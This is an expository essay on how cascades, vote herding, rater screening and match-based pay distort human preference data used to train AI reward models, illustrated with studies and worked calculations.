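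People who make the same guess one after another may still be using their own evidence, and a stronger clue might have changed their minds. For this reason, Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, recorded participants' beliefs as well as their choices.

### Finer scales, varied tastes and new evidence

In the simple model a rater can choose only A or B, so a rater who is 51% sure of A leaves the same record as one who is 99% sure. If later raters could see each rater's exact confidence, they could infer that rater's impression and no cascade would start. In Banerjee's model, however, herds can form even though people can choose any point on a line. They earn something only if they hit one unknown spot exactly, so copying someone who may have hit it is better than adjusting one's answer slightly towards one's own evidence.

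A few extra options don't reliably help. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who each choose an answer from 0 to 1, when the truth is either 0 or 1, and lose the square of the distance between their answer and the truth. Suppose each person's evidence is right 70% of the time and the only options are 0, ½ and 1. Someone who follows their own evidence loses $0.3 \times 1^2 = 0.3$ on average, while someone who picks ½ always loses $(1/2)^2 = 0.25$. The first person therefore picks ½ whatever their evidence, which reveals nothing about that evidence and leaves the next person in the same position, so everyone picks ½. With five options, the typical error of the group's eventual choice falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when evidence is right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three.

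A "tie" button could work like that middle option if raters lose more by being wrong than by abstaining, and if they can see one another's ties. A finer scale with no tie option, like Anthropic's early one, would give later raters more information than a choice between A and B, if they could see the earlier ratings.

Varied tastes weaken cascades because they make other people's choices poorer evidence of what a rater would like. Suppose a quarter of raters want the opposite of what the rest want, such as brevity instead of detail, and everyone knows this. For a rater in the majority, an earlier pick now identifies the answer she would like with probability $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.60$. Two picks for A give odds of $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to one in its favor. If her own impression favors B, it outweighs them at 2.33 to one, so a cascade needs a lead of three picks.

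When a cascade does start, raters in the majority all choose A whatever their impressions. Those in the minority draw the opposite conclusion from the same history and all choose B. The labels settle at about three to one, although nobody is using their own impression any more. So disagreement among raters doesn't rule out a cascade.

New evidence breaks cascades easily because so little evidence supports them. Suppose a thousand raters have picked A, and someone then posts a note favouring B that is as reliable as one rater's impression. A's lead in the evidence shrinks from two impressions to one. The next rater whose impression favours B now has balanced evidence and picks B. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such cascades fragile. Even a reasonable chance that the right answer has changed can return people to their own judgement.

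Letting people wait is a less reliable way to prevent cascades. *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?* (Bistritz, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019) studies buyers who can wait to buy until they see what others do. As long as waiting reduces their payoff, a cascade becomes almost certain as the group grows, and it starts after only a small part of the group's information has been revealed.

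### Going along with a wrong majority

Informational cascades are most plausible when the question is hard. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch used a question easy enough to answer without help. In the experiment described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and took turns saying aloud which of three lines on one card was the same length as a line on another. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The wrong lines differed from the correct length by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

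The remaining student nearly always sat second to last, so he heard almost everyone else before he spoke. The others had orders not to argue with him, look directly at him or act surprised at his answers (Asch, 1956, *Studies of Independence and Conformity*). People who judged the lines alone made errors less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced the majority gave its wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

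About a quarter of the participants never yielded to the majority, and some yielded nearly always. Textbooks tend to stress the yielding. Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that 16 mentioned that 75% of participants went along with the majority at least once, but none mentioned that 95% defied it at least once, according to the British Psychological Society.

Asch's study is the standard example of conformity, but some of his participants were learning from the majority's answers. In interviews afterwards, several of those who yielded most said they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right." Others yielded to avoid spoiling the experiment, or because they thought the disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Some of those who held out had come to believe the majority was right but felt obliged to report what they saw. Everyone who yielded underestimated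 how often they had done so, so raters' own accounts of whether they copied may be unreliable too.

A rational learner would have yielded more often than these students did. If everyone is right 99% of the time and judges independently, then when one person disagrees with you, each of you is equally likely to be right, and a second dissenter should persuade you. Asch's participants gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents made little difference, and the rate with fifteen was 31.2%. Like the people guessing urns, the students gave their own evidence more weight than a rational learner would.

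The levelling off after three fits both mechanisms. Someone who is afraid of standing out may feel as exposed before three people as before fifteen. Someone who is trying to learn from the others gains little from hearing more of them if they suspect that the later speakers are copying the first. Many of those who yielded did suspect the others of being "sheep".

Asch's experiments with dissenters are clearer evidence of conformity. When one other person gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Participants could have been learning from that person, whose answers were evidence for the right line. In another version, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and a single dissenter chose the worst one. Errors fell to 9%, even though the dissenter gave no support for the correct answer. The simplest explanation is that participants found it easier to disagree once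 somebody else had. But they might also have learned from the dissent that people in the group could misjudge lines, so the result isn't decisive.

Raters usually work alone at a screen, so the pressure to conform is more likely to come from pay, a reviewer's approval or the risk of losing the work. The two mechanisms also call for different remedies. A note saying that the popular answer gets the physics wrong would change Ben's choice but not Chidi's, since Chidi already preferred the other answer. Hiding the earlier picks makes Ben judge for himself, but Chidi can still guess what the majority will say. Bikhchandani and colleagues draw the same contrast for groups, where uniform behaviour is much more robust when deviants face penalties than it is in a cascade.

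### How many labels the copies are worth

Whatever the motive, ten raters who partly copied one another push the score as hard as ten who didn't.

A short calculation shows how much evidence such labels contain. Code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, and let each label have variance $v$. The average of $n$ independent labels has variance $v/n$. If any two labels have correlation $c$, the variance of the average is

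$$\frac{v}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)c\bigr)$$

This is what one would get from a smaller number of independent labels, the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

With a correlation of $c = 0.3$, ten labels give as much information as $10/3.7 = 2.7$ independent labels. If 60% of people prefer A, the share choosing A in a sample of ten independent raters typically differs from the true figure by about 15 percentage points. With this correlation, it differs by about 30, so the majority in the sample often chooses B.

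Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem, because the effective number of labels can never exceed $1/c$. At a correlation of $c = 0.3$, a hundred labels are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and so are a million. Small correlations also matter in a large batch. At $c = 0.01$, a thousand labels are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. A shared instruction that nudges all the labels in a batch the same way can therefore lose as much information as a little copying, even when raters have no earlier answer to copy.

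In this formula, $c$ is the correlation that remains once the true score gap is fixed. It excludes agreement that arises because one answer is plainly better, so its value can't be taken directly from an agreement rate.

### How copying moves the score

Correlated labels make a score less certain, and copying can also shift it. Suppose 60% of raters privately prefer A. Each rater sees which answer is ahead so far, and half of them choose the leading answer regardless of their own preference.

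If the screen shows A ahead, the copiers, 50% of all raters, choose A. Of the other half, 60% choose A, which adds another 30%. In total 80% choose A. If the screen shows B ahead, the copiers all choose B, and only the 30% remain for A. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these shares into score gaps:

| Shown as ahead | Share choosing A | Score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60% | 0.41 |
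| A | 80% | 1.39 |
| B | 30% | −0.85 |

The raters have the same preferences in all three rows. With A on display, the gap is more than three times what it should be, and with B on display it has the wrong sign. The result can reverse even when fewer than half the raters copy. If a share $k$ of them copy a display that favours B, the share choosing A is $0.6(1-k)$, which falls below one half once $k$ exceeds one sixth.

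Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. In the ideal case, it multiplies the language model's original odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the score gap and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With $\beta = 0.5$, scores learned from the private preferences would multiply those odds by 2.25. Scores learned from labels collected with A on display would multiply them by 16, and scores learned from labels collected with B on display would cut them to less than a fifth of their original value.

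A reward model pools similar comparisons, so whether such errors survive training depends on whether they cancel across pairs. Suppose later raters see only the first rater's choice, and consider many similar pairs, in each of which 60% of raters prefer answer A. The later raters will see A chosen on 60% of the pairs and B on 40%. They choose A 80% of the time when shown A and 30% when shown B, so the overall share choosing A is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, which is correct. Individual pairs are badly off, but on average the copying adds only noise. The correlation between later labels on the same pair is $k^2$, or 0.25 here, so ten of them carry about as much information as three independent labels.

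The errors no longer cancel if the screen shows a majority. The majority of five independent raters favours A on 68% of these pairs, and showing it raises the overall share for A to 64%, a gap of 0.58. As the displayed majority is based on more independent votes, the gap approaches 1.39. Cascades also exaggerate the gap. If raters' own impressions are right 70% of the time, independent labels imply a gap of 0.85 in favour of the better answer. Labels from raters already in a cascade are right 84.5% of the time and imply a gap of 1.69, exactly twice as large.

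Pooling also fails when the early choices favour a feature the reward model can detect in the text. If the first people to vote prefer long answers, the longer answer will be ahead on many pairs when the others look. The copiers then add their votes to it, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher from the labels of people who may not have cared about length.

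## Herding in public votes that become preference data

Paid raters seldom see one another's choices, but people who vote on websites usually do. The discussion site Reddit and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange let users vote posts up or down and show a running score beside each post. In the early 2020s, researchers turned millions of these scores into comparisons for training reward models.

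### From votes to comparisons

Anthropic used public votes to get more out of small sets of paid comparisons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained their reward models on pairs of texts from public websites before training them on the smaller sets. The public data contained 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

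Each Stack Exchange answer received a score of

$$\log_2(1+\text{upvotes}), \text{ rounded to the nearest whole number,}$$

plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. The team then paired answers to the same question that had different scores. Rounding removes many small differences, since an answer with 5 upvotes and one with 10 both score 3. For Reddit, the team took two comments from the same discussion and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. The paper describes no adjustment for when each comment was posted.

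Researchers at Stanford considered it essential to adjust for when comments were posted, because an early comment has more time to collect votes and can outscore a better one that came later. Their Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), last updated in 2023, has 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, which are Reddit's topic forums. It includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose one reply arrives at noon and finishes with 20 points, and another arrives at two o'clock and finishes with 50. SHP could include this pair, because a head start can't explain the second reply's lead. If the scores were reversed, SHP would leave the pair out, because the noon reply's lead could have come from quality or from exposure.

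This rule deals with the head start but not with other kinds of luck. The first two people to read the later reply may have happened to like it, and their votes would have raised its displayed score and moved it up the page. The rule also makes the later comment the winner of every pair, so a reward model can learn to favour anything that distinguishes late comments from early ones. For example, long answers take longer to write, so they may be over-represented among the winners. Anthropic's Reddit pairs probably favour quick replies instead, because nothing offsets the head start.

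Labels in both datasets also show only which answer had the larger vote total, whereas a paid rater's label records one person's choice. Suppose 55% of readers prefer answer A, and a thousand of them vote independently for their preferred answer. A would win more than 99% of such contests. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% share corresponds to a score gap of 0.20, but a reward model trained to predict the winners would learn a gap above 4.6. The labels would therefore exaggerate the preference even if no voter had copied another.

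Stanford warns in the SHP dataset's documentation that a high score attracts more upvotes, so the labels may differ from those that independent voters would have produced. Models trained on SHP pick the higher-scoring comment about 72% of the time, but this figure measures how well they predict public votes, including any herding in them.

A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, added Stack Exchange and contains between one and ten million examples. It was still available for download in September 2025, although that doesn't show whether anyone was training new models on it.

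### What one extra vote does

Researchers can test whether visible votes influence later ones by adding votes at random. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), on a small social news site that resembled Reddit. According to Glenski and Weninger's summary in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), a single upvote on a new comment significantly raised its final count, while a single downvote had little effect.

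Glenski and Weninger ran similar experiments on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability. The vote came at once or after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers removed their own vote from it. Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%.

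A few very popular posts account for much of the average increase. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, an earlier report on the same posts, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) found that the extra upvote left the median score at 2, while the downvote lowered it to 1. But posts that received the upvote were 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

However, the preference datasets use comments. In a parallel experiment on comments, a random downvote lowered the final score by 37.4% on average, and a random upvote did not significantly raise the average score. This is nearly the reverse of what Muchnik and his co-authors found.

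The comment result is less trustworthy than the one for posts. The group sizes in the post experiment are well within what chance would produce, but those in the comment experiment are not. If the program assigned comments to the three groups with equal probability, each group should have contained about 32,200, give or take a few hundred. Glenski and Weninger list 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 left alone, an imbalance that chance can't plausibly explain. Either the assignment wasn't equal or comments dropped out of some groups more than others, so the groups may not have been comparable. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 128,316 comments instead of 96,486, which is the sum if the downvoted group is counted twice.)

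### Copying or exposure

A vote on Reddit changes the score that later readers see and moves the post up or down the page, because Reddit's default rankings depend on votes. Glenski and Weninger attribute the rise in post scores largely to this change in position. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so a post that more people see will usually end up with a higher score, even if every reader judges it independently.

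A post's final score is roughly

$$\text{score} \approx V \times (u-d)$$

where $V$ is the number of people who see it, $u$ is the chance that a viewer votes it up and $d$ the chance that a viewer votes it down. The score rises by 11% if 11% more people see the post, or if the same number of people see it and $u-d$ rises by 11%. Only a change in how people vote would be herding. The experiment measured final scores but not views, so it can't separate the two.

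Exposure may also explain why downvotes hurt comments so much. Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments in a discussion by default, and Glenski and Weninger suggest that a single downvote could push a comment out of the default view when the discussion was long. Readers who never saw the comment could not copy the downvote or correct it.

A natural experiment on Hacker News, a technology news site, shows how much exposure affects upvotes. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, selected articles that had entered the site's main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. The scores and ages of the other articles at the time determined whether such an article started on the first page or the second. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second. Both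 groups started with the same score, so the displayed score can't explain how the difference began, although it may have widened it later.

Popularity can also direct people's attention without changing their judgement. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, set up a website where visitors could listen to songs by unknown artists and download the ones they liked. The site assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, it ranked the songs by their downloads within that world and displayed the counts. In the ninth, it shuffled the songs and hid the counts, to measure what people liked without influence from others.

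As Stoddard recounts, a song could be a hit in one world and go almost unnoticed in another. Better songs were more popular on average, but popularity was fairly predictable only for the best and worst songs. Small early differences grew because songs with more downloads moved up the list and visitors preferred to try songs others had downloaded.

Krumme and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment and found that other people's downloads influenced which songs visitors listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Total downloads were therefore a poor guide to what people liked, but the share of listeners who downloaded a song was not distorted in this way.

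The experiment by Muchnik and his co-authors is better evidence that people copy votes. The site they used ordered comments by time, not by score, so an extra upvote couldn't move a comment up the page. The final count was most likely higher because people saw the extra vote and it influenced them. The site also had a network of friends, which Reddit mostly lacks, so the effect on Reddit could be larger or smaller.

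Many Reddit voters have little evidence of their own to weigh against other people's votes. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded the activity of 309 volunteers for a year and found that they voted on 73% of posts without first opening the content or the comments. Some may have needed only the headline. The figure covers only posts, and people can read a comment without opening anything, so it may be a poor guide to the votes that became preference data. Reddit users surveyed about their reasons for voting reported that other people's votes had little influence on them, but such reports may be as unreliable as those of Asch's participants.

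Exposure and copying require different remedies. If the problem is exposure, a developer could divide each comment's votes by the number of people who saw it, or show everyone both comments, as in a paid comparison. Neither would help if people had copied earlier votes, because the score they saw would have changed how they voted. The site would have to hide the score until each person had voted. Outsiders can't correct for exposure directly, because the public data don't include how many people saw a comment without voting.

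### How well scores match independent preferences

Stoddard tried to estimate what the votes would have been without these influences. He defined an article's quality as the score it would receive if the site showed every article to the same number of people and hid the votes. In 2014 he collected data from Hacker News and several subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks, and modelled the number of votes an article received in each interval:

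$$\text{expected votes} = \exp\bigl(p + q + \beta_1 \times \text{age} + \beta_2 \times \log(\text{score})\bigr)$$

Here $p$ captures the article's position on the page and $q$ its quality. The other terms account for articles becoming stale and for the influence of the displayed score. If two articles get the same number of votes but one is much lower on the page, the model gives the lower one a higher $q$.

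Stoddard checked a similar model against the music experiment. It used data from only the eight worlds with visible counts and predicted the relative number of downloads in the ninth world well, although it underestimated every count. The model can therefore recover independent preferences from influenced choices, at least when it has data from several worlds with the same songs, but Reddit data comes from only one world.

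The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 on the five subreddits. Stoddard concluded that popularity reflected quality more strongly than he had expected.

His data leave out most of the articles that nobody noticed. People submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, but only about 1,500 reached the main ranking. The rest received too little attention for the model to estimate their quality, and early luck may matter most for these articles. He cites a study by Gilbert that found more than half of popular images on Reddit were reposts of earlier submissions, some of which had received no upvotes the first time.

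Two of the five correlations also come from a model that didn't correct for the displayed score. Stoddard dropped that correction for the news and pictures subreddits because it led to the implausible result that articles in positions 200 to 300 got more views than those in the top 50. If voters there copied one another, the model's quality estimates could include that effect.

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) tested Reddit scores against the choices of people who couldn't see them. An online game showed players two images from the same subreddit, with their titles. It revealed the scores only after players had chosen the image they preferred and guessed which had done better on Reddit. The game collected 20,674 judgements from 2,660 people on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

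In 68.0% of pairs (±4.6 percentage points), the majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score. This rose to nearly 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, though the game contained few such pairs. Individual players preferred the higher-scoring image only 54.0% of the time. That corresponds to a gap of 0.16 under the Bradley-Terry formula, so a label derived from the scores would have predicted a given person's choice only slightly better than chance.

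The two studies' figures are quite close, although Glenski and colleagues' description of Reddit scores as relatively poor predictors of preference seems to contradict Stoddard's conclusion. If quality and score behave like two correlated normal variables, Stoddard's correlations imply that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen articles is the better one between 69% and 80% of the time. For the pictures subreddit, which both studies included, the figure is 72%. The game's pairs often had similar scores, so one would expect a somewhat lower figure there.

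The game doesn't show how much of the mismatch came from herding. Glenski and colleagues attribute it mainly to social influence and the design of the sites, but other explanations are possible. Many players came from a forum about web games, and they judged the images months or years after people had voted on them. Players were also closely divided on many pairs. Only 10% of pairs had a kappa above 0.40, the level reached when about 82% of players prefer the same image. When preferences are nearly even, a second group of fifty players could easily favor the other image. Showing the scores to a random half of the players before they chose would have measured copying directly.

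The game's results support building preference data only from pairs with a large difference in score. Stanford also found that training on pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other, with at most five pairs per post, improved accuracy on many of the closer pairs. However, that test measured how accurately models predicted Reddit scores. The game provides some evidence that large differences also reflect independent preferences, but it used images, and people may judge cat photographs more reliably than legal advice.

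### Ratings that do not correct themselves

One might hope that early mistakes would fade as more people vote. Much of the earlier theory on star ratings supports this, but Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, show that it depends on who copies. In their model, people rate an item between 0 and 1, one after another. Each has a private rating $r$, sees the average so far, $x$, and posts

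$$R = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)r$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that person gives to the displayed average. If new ratings tend to be higher than the average, the average rises, and if they tend to be lower, it falls. It can settle only where the expected new rating equals the average already on display. When $\lambda$ doesn't depend on $x$, this happens at

$$R^* = \mu - \frac{\text{Cov}(\lambda, r)}{1-E[\lambda]}$$

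where $\mu$ is the average that independent ratings would have produced and $E[\lambda]$ is the average weight people give to the display.

If people who like the item copy as much as people who don't, the covariance is zero and the average eventually settles at $\mu$, though copying slows the correction. Suppose instead that half the raters privately give the item 0.9 and ignore the displayed average, while the other half privately give it 0.5 and put a weight of 0.8 on the displayed average. Then $\mu$ is 0.7, but the average settles at 0.83 because the second group's own opinions get a weight of only 0.2. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because each new group of raters behaves in the same way.

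Early raters can even determine the final result if people copy the displayed average more when their own opinion is further from it, perhaps because they suspect their experience was unusual. Suppose half the raters privately give an item 1 and half give it 0, and the displayed average is 0.6. Under the rule that Kontalexi and colleagues used in their simulations, the raters who favour 1 give that average a weight of two thirds and post 0.73 on average. Those who favour 0 are as far from it as possible, so they copy it completely and post 0.6. New ratings therefore average 0.67, which raises the displayed average and, in turn, the ratings that follow. The average climbs towards 1, although half the raters would have given the item 0. If it had started at 0.4, it would have fallen towards 0.

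A few early ratings can't change the long-run result if people copy less when the average is further from their own opinion, because the model then has only one resting point. The long-run result may still differ from $\mu$.

Kontalexi and colleagues haven't shown which pattern is more common on real sites. Their model also describes an average that can go up or down, whereas on Reddit each upvote adds to a total and can change who sees the comment next. Still, a developer who keeps only comments with thousands of votes will remove much of the random noise but may not reduce the effects of copying.

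### Voting without a visible count

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids the most obvious source of herding because visitors can't see how others voted on the same pair of answers. Each visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes before learning which models wrote them.

However, hiding the votes doesn't make people careful or honest. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) found that 10% poor-quality votes can change models' Arena rankings by up to five places. They considered both apathetic visitors, who have little reason to vote carefully, and adversarial ones trying to promote a particular model.

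Careless and hostile votes affect a reward estimate differently. Suppose 60% of honest voters prefer A, which gives a score gap of 0.41. If 10% of all votes are coin flips, A's share falls to 59% and the gap to 0.36. Careless votes bring every pair closer to a tie and can change the order of models that are nearly level, but they don't consistently favour one side. If 10% of votes instead come from hostile voters who always choose B, A's share falls to 54% and the gap to 0.16. Hostile voters can act together without seeing one another's votes if they can recognise which answer came from the model they support. With 10% of all votes, they can reverse any result in which fewer than about 56% of honest voters prefer A.

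## When agreement is a condition of the work

Even if raters can't see one another's labels, a company can make those labels more alike. It can hire people who agree with its researchers, correct new raters until they do, pay them for matching their colleagues, and throw out labels that differ from the rest. These measures remove careless work, but they can also remove honest disagreement.

### Hiring and filtering

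OpenAI screened applicants for the InstructGPT project partly by comparing their rankings of model outputs with those of its researchers. A test like this can change the mix of preferences among raters without changing any individual's preferences. Suppose 60% of applicants like polite answers, as the researchers do, and 40% like blunt ones. The test has 20 comparisons, and tone affects the choice in only some of them. Applicants who like polite answers match the researchers 85% of the time, and those who like blunt answers match them 65% of the time. With a pass mark of 15, about 93% of the first group passes but only 25% of the second. The share of people who like blunt answers falls from 40% of applicants to 15% of the raters hired.

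In the InstructGPT figures, the labelers who passed the screening test agreed with one another slightly less often than the held-out group, who never took it, so the figures don't show such a narrowing. Either the test did little to make the screened group uniform, or the groups differed in some other way.

Filtering happens after the labels are collected, as when NVIDIA kept only the three closest ratings of each HelpSteer2 response. If the same rule were applied to five raters choosing between two answers, the three remaining labels would always agree perfectly, even if every rater had tossed a coin, because at least three of the five labels must match. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, but some of the rise in its weighted kappa would have occurred regardless of the quality of the ratings.

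If the discarded ratings are careless mistakes, the remaining ones are a better guide to what careful raters think. If they come from a minority with a different taste, the filter removes most of that minority's labels. Suppose 20% of raters prefer the blunt answer to the polite one on every pair. After the company keeps three matching labels out of five, only 6% of the surviving labels favour the blunt answer, because those labels survive only where at least three of the five raters chose it. The Bradley-Terry gap in favour of the polite answer doubles, from 1.39 to 2.79.

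Outsiders can't easily tell how common these practices are. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported where the annotators came from for 90.4% of tasks but mentioned training them for only 18.7%. Researchers presumably trained annotators for some of the other tasks without reporting it. Filtering is even harder to count. When two people read the same papers to see whether the researchers had discarded any annotations, they gave the same answer for 66.2% of tasks, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.194. Any estimate of how often researchers filter labels would therefore depend heavily on who read the papers.

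### Teaching raters a rule

OpenAI's summarisation project had no untrained comparison group, so nobody knows how its labelers would have chosen without their training. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments that did include an untrained comparison group, although the participants judged paths in a simple computer game rather than AI responses.

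In the game, a van drives around a grid. It loses points for moving, gains one for collecting a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these values and then chose between pairs of short paths. They could compare two paths by *score so far*, the points collected along the way, or by *regret*, the points lost compared with the best possible driving. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the destination can have a higher score so far than another path but also higher regret. A method for learning rewards from people's choices relies on an assumption about which rule they use, and it learns the wrong rewards if that assumption is false. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to make people follow the rule that the method assumed.

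The researchers tried three interventions. The first displayed each path's score so far or its regret beside the path, without telling participants to use the number. The second taught participants to calculate that number and choose by it, and corrected them on practice pairs. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that followed the intended rule.

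| Intervention | Intended rule | Raters (influenced, control) | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on display | score so far | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | score so far | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | score so far | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
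| Reworded question | score so far | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying a number moved choices by 20 to 27 percentage points. Training had a similar effect for score so far but a smaller one for regret, which untrained people already tended to follow. Rewording the question moved choices towards score so far but not towards regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, rewording did not significantly change the share of choices that followed the intended rule.

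The results of the smaller experiments are less certain than their significance tests suggest, because the tests treat labels from the same person as independent. Each trained group's 500 or so labels came from ten participants. If the correlation between one person's labels is just 0.1, fifty of them carry about as much information as eight or nine independent labels. The 22-point shift after training is probably real, but the 10-point shift after rewording, with nine people in each group, may not be.

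Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their preferences, not what people want. Their follow-up survey partly supports this. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants trained to choose by the score so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. So people applied a rule that many of them only half accepted, much as Chidi picks the answer he expects the majority to pick. But the researchers had also told participants what to want, by fixing the points. A rater comparing two pieces of advice has their own standards, and weeks of correction might change those standards too.

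Making people follow the assumed rule usually improved the learned rewards. In the original game, however, rewards learned from people trained to judge by the score so far led to good driving less often than rewards learned from the untrained group.

### Questions with set answers

Companies also check raters by mixing in *golden questions*, comparisons whose answers they have already settled. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these should have nearly certain answers and look like the ordinary work. If an item instructs the rater to pick the first option, its answer is certain, but even a careless rater can spot it.

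To find better golden questions, the team ran an existing reward model over unlabelled pairs and chose those where its predicted probability was furthest from 50%. On most of the six public datasets tested, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of human labels in the 10% of pairs with the most confident predictions. The team then compared these disguised questions with obvious ones in an experiment with 90 people recruited through Prolific. People who got every golden question right were more accurate on the rest of the work than people who missed at least one, and the difference was larger when the golden questions were disguised.

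"Accurate" here has to mean agreement with a reference label, and the reward model's confidence scores reflect earlier raters' preferences. If those raters liked long answers, the scores may be highest for pairs in which one answer is much longer. A careful rater who values brevity will then fail the test, and the next reward model will be trained on labels from the people who passed. A rater who gives the expected answer 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of doing so twenty times in a row, so a fair pass mark has to allow some misses.

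*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, proposes checking raters against themselves instead, because careful raters can legitimately differ and disagreeing with an expert is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose a rater reads 90% of pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. Her careful judgments never change on a second reading, but they match the expert's on only half the pairs. She agrees with the expert 50% of the time, the same rate as someone who tosses a coin for every pair. If both raters labelled the same pairs twice, she would repeat her choice about 90% of the time and the coin-tosser 50%. The check catches random clicking, but not someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either.

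### Paying raters to match

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper beauty contest. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win picks the faces she expects the other readers to pick, rather than those she finds prettiest or thinks most people find prettiest. She knows that the other readers are making the same calculation.

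Suppose a rater is comparing a blunt response with a polite one. She prefers the blunt response and expects 20% of her colleagues to choose it. The company pays her ten cents if her label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. She expects to earn two cents on average by choosing the blunt response and eight by choosing the polite one, so she chooses the polite one unless honesty is worth more than six cents to her.

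If everyone who likes the blunt response makes the same calculation, no label will favour it. This would happen even if 40% of raters liked it, as long as each wrongly believed they were in a small minority, and the labels would then seem to confirm that belief. A cascade requires early choices that later raters can see, but here a shared expectation is enough. If raters had expected the blunt response to win, the same bonus would have produced unanimous labels for it.

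Paying raters to match each other does less harm when they expect most others to judge as they do. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*) shows that honesty maximises the expected payment if each rater, whatever their own judgement, thinks a colleague is more likely to share it than to hold any other. Raters whose impressions of two answers are right 70% of the time meet this condition when either answer is equally likely to be better, because two such impressions agree 58% of the time. The blunt rater doesn't meet it. So a bonus for matching does little damage on questions of fact where nobody knows in advance which answer will be popular, and most damage where raters know their taste is unusual.

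### Paying for surprisingly common answers

*Peer prediction* is the general name for payment schemes that compare raters' reports with one another and try to make honesty pay, without anyone knowing the right answer. One of the best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than raters predicted:

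$$\text{information score} = \ln\frac{\text{share of raters who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average is a geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms. Suppose all raters predict that 20% will choose blunt, and 40% do. Choosing blunt earns $\ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69$, and choosing polite earns $\ln(0.6/0.8) = -0.29$. If raters were paid for matching instead, those who chose polite would have done better.

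Raters also receive a separate score for their predictions. If $x_k$ is the share who chose answer $k$ and $y_k$ is the share a rater predicted, the rater earns

$$\text{prediction score} = \sum_k x_k \ln\frac{y_k}{x_k}$$

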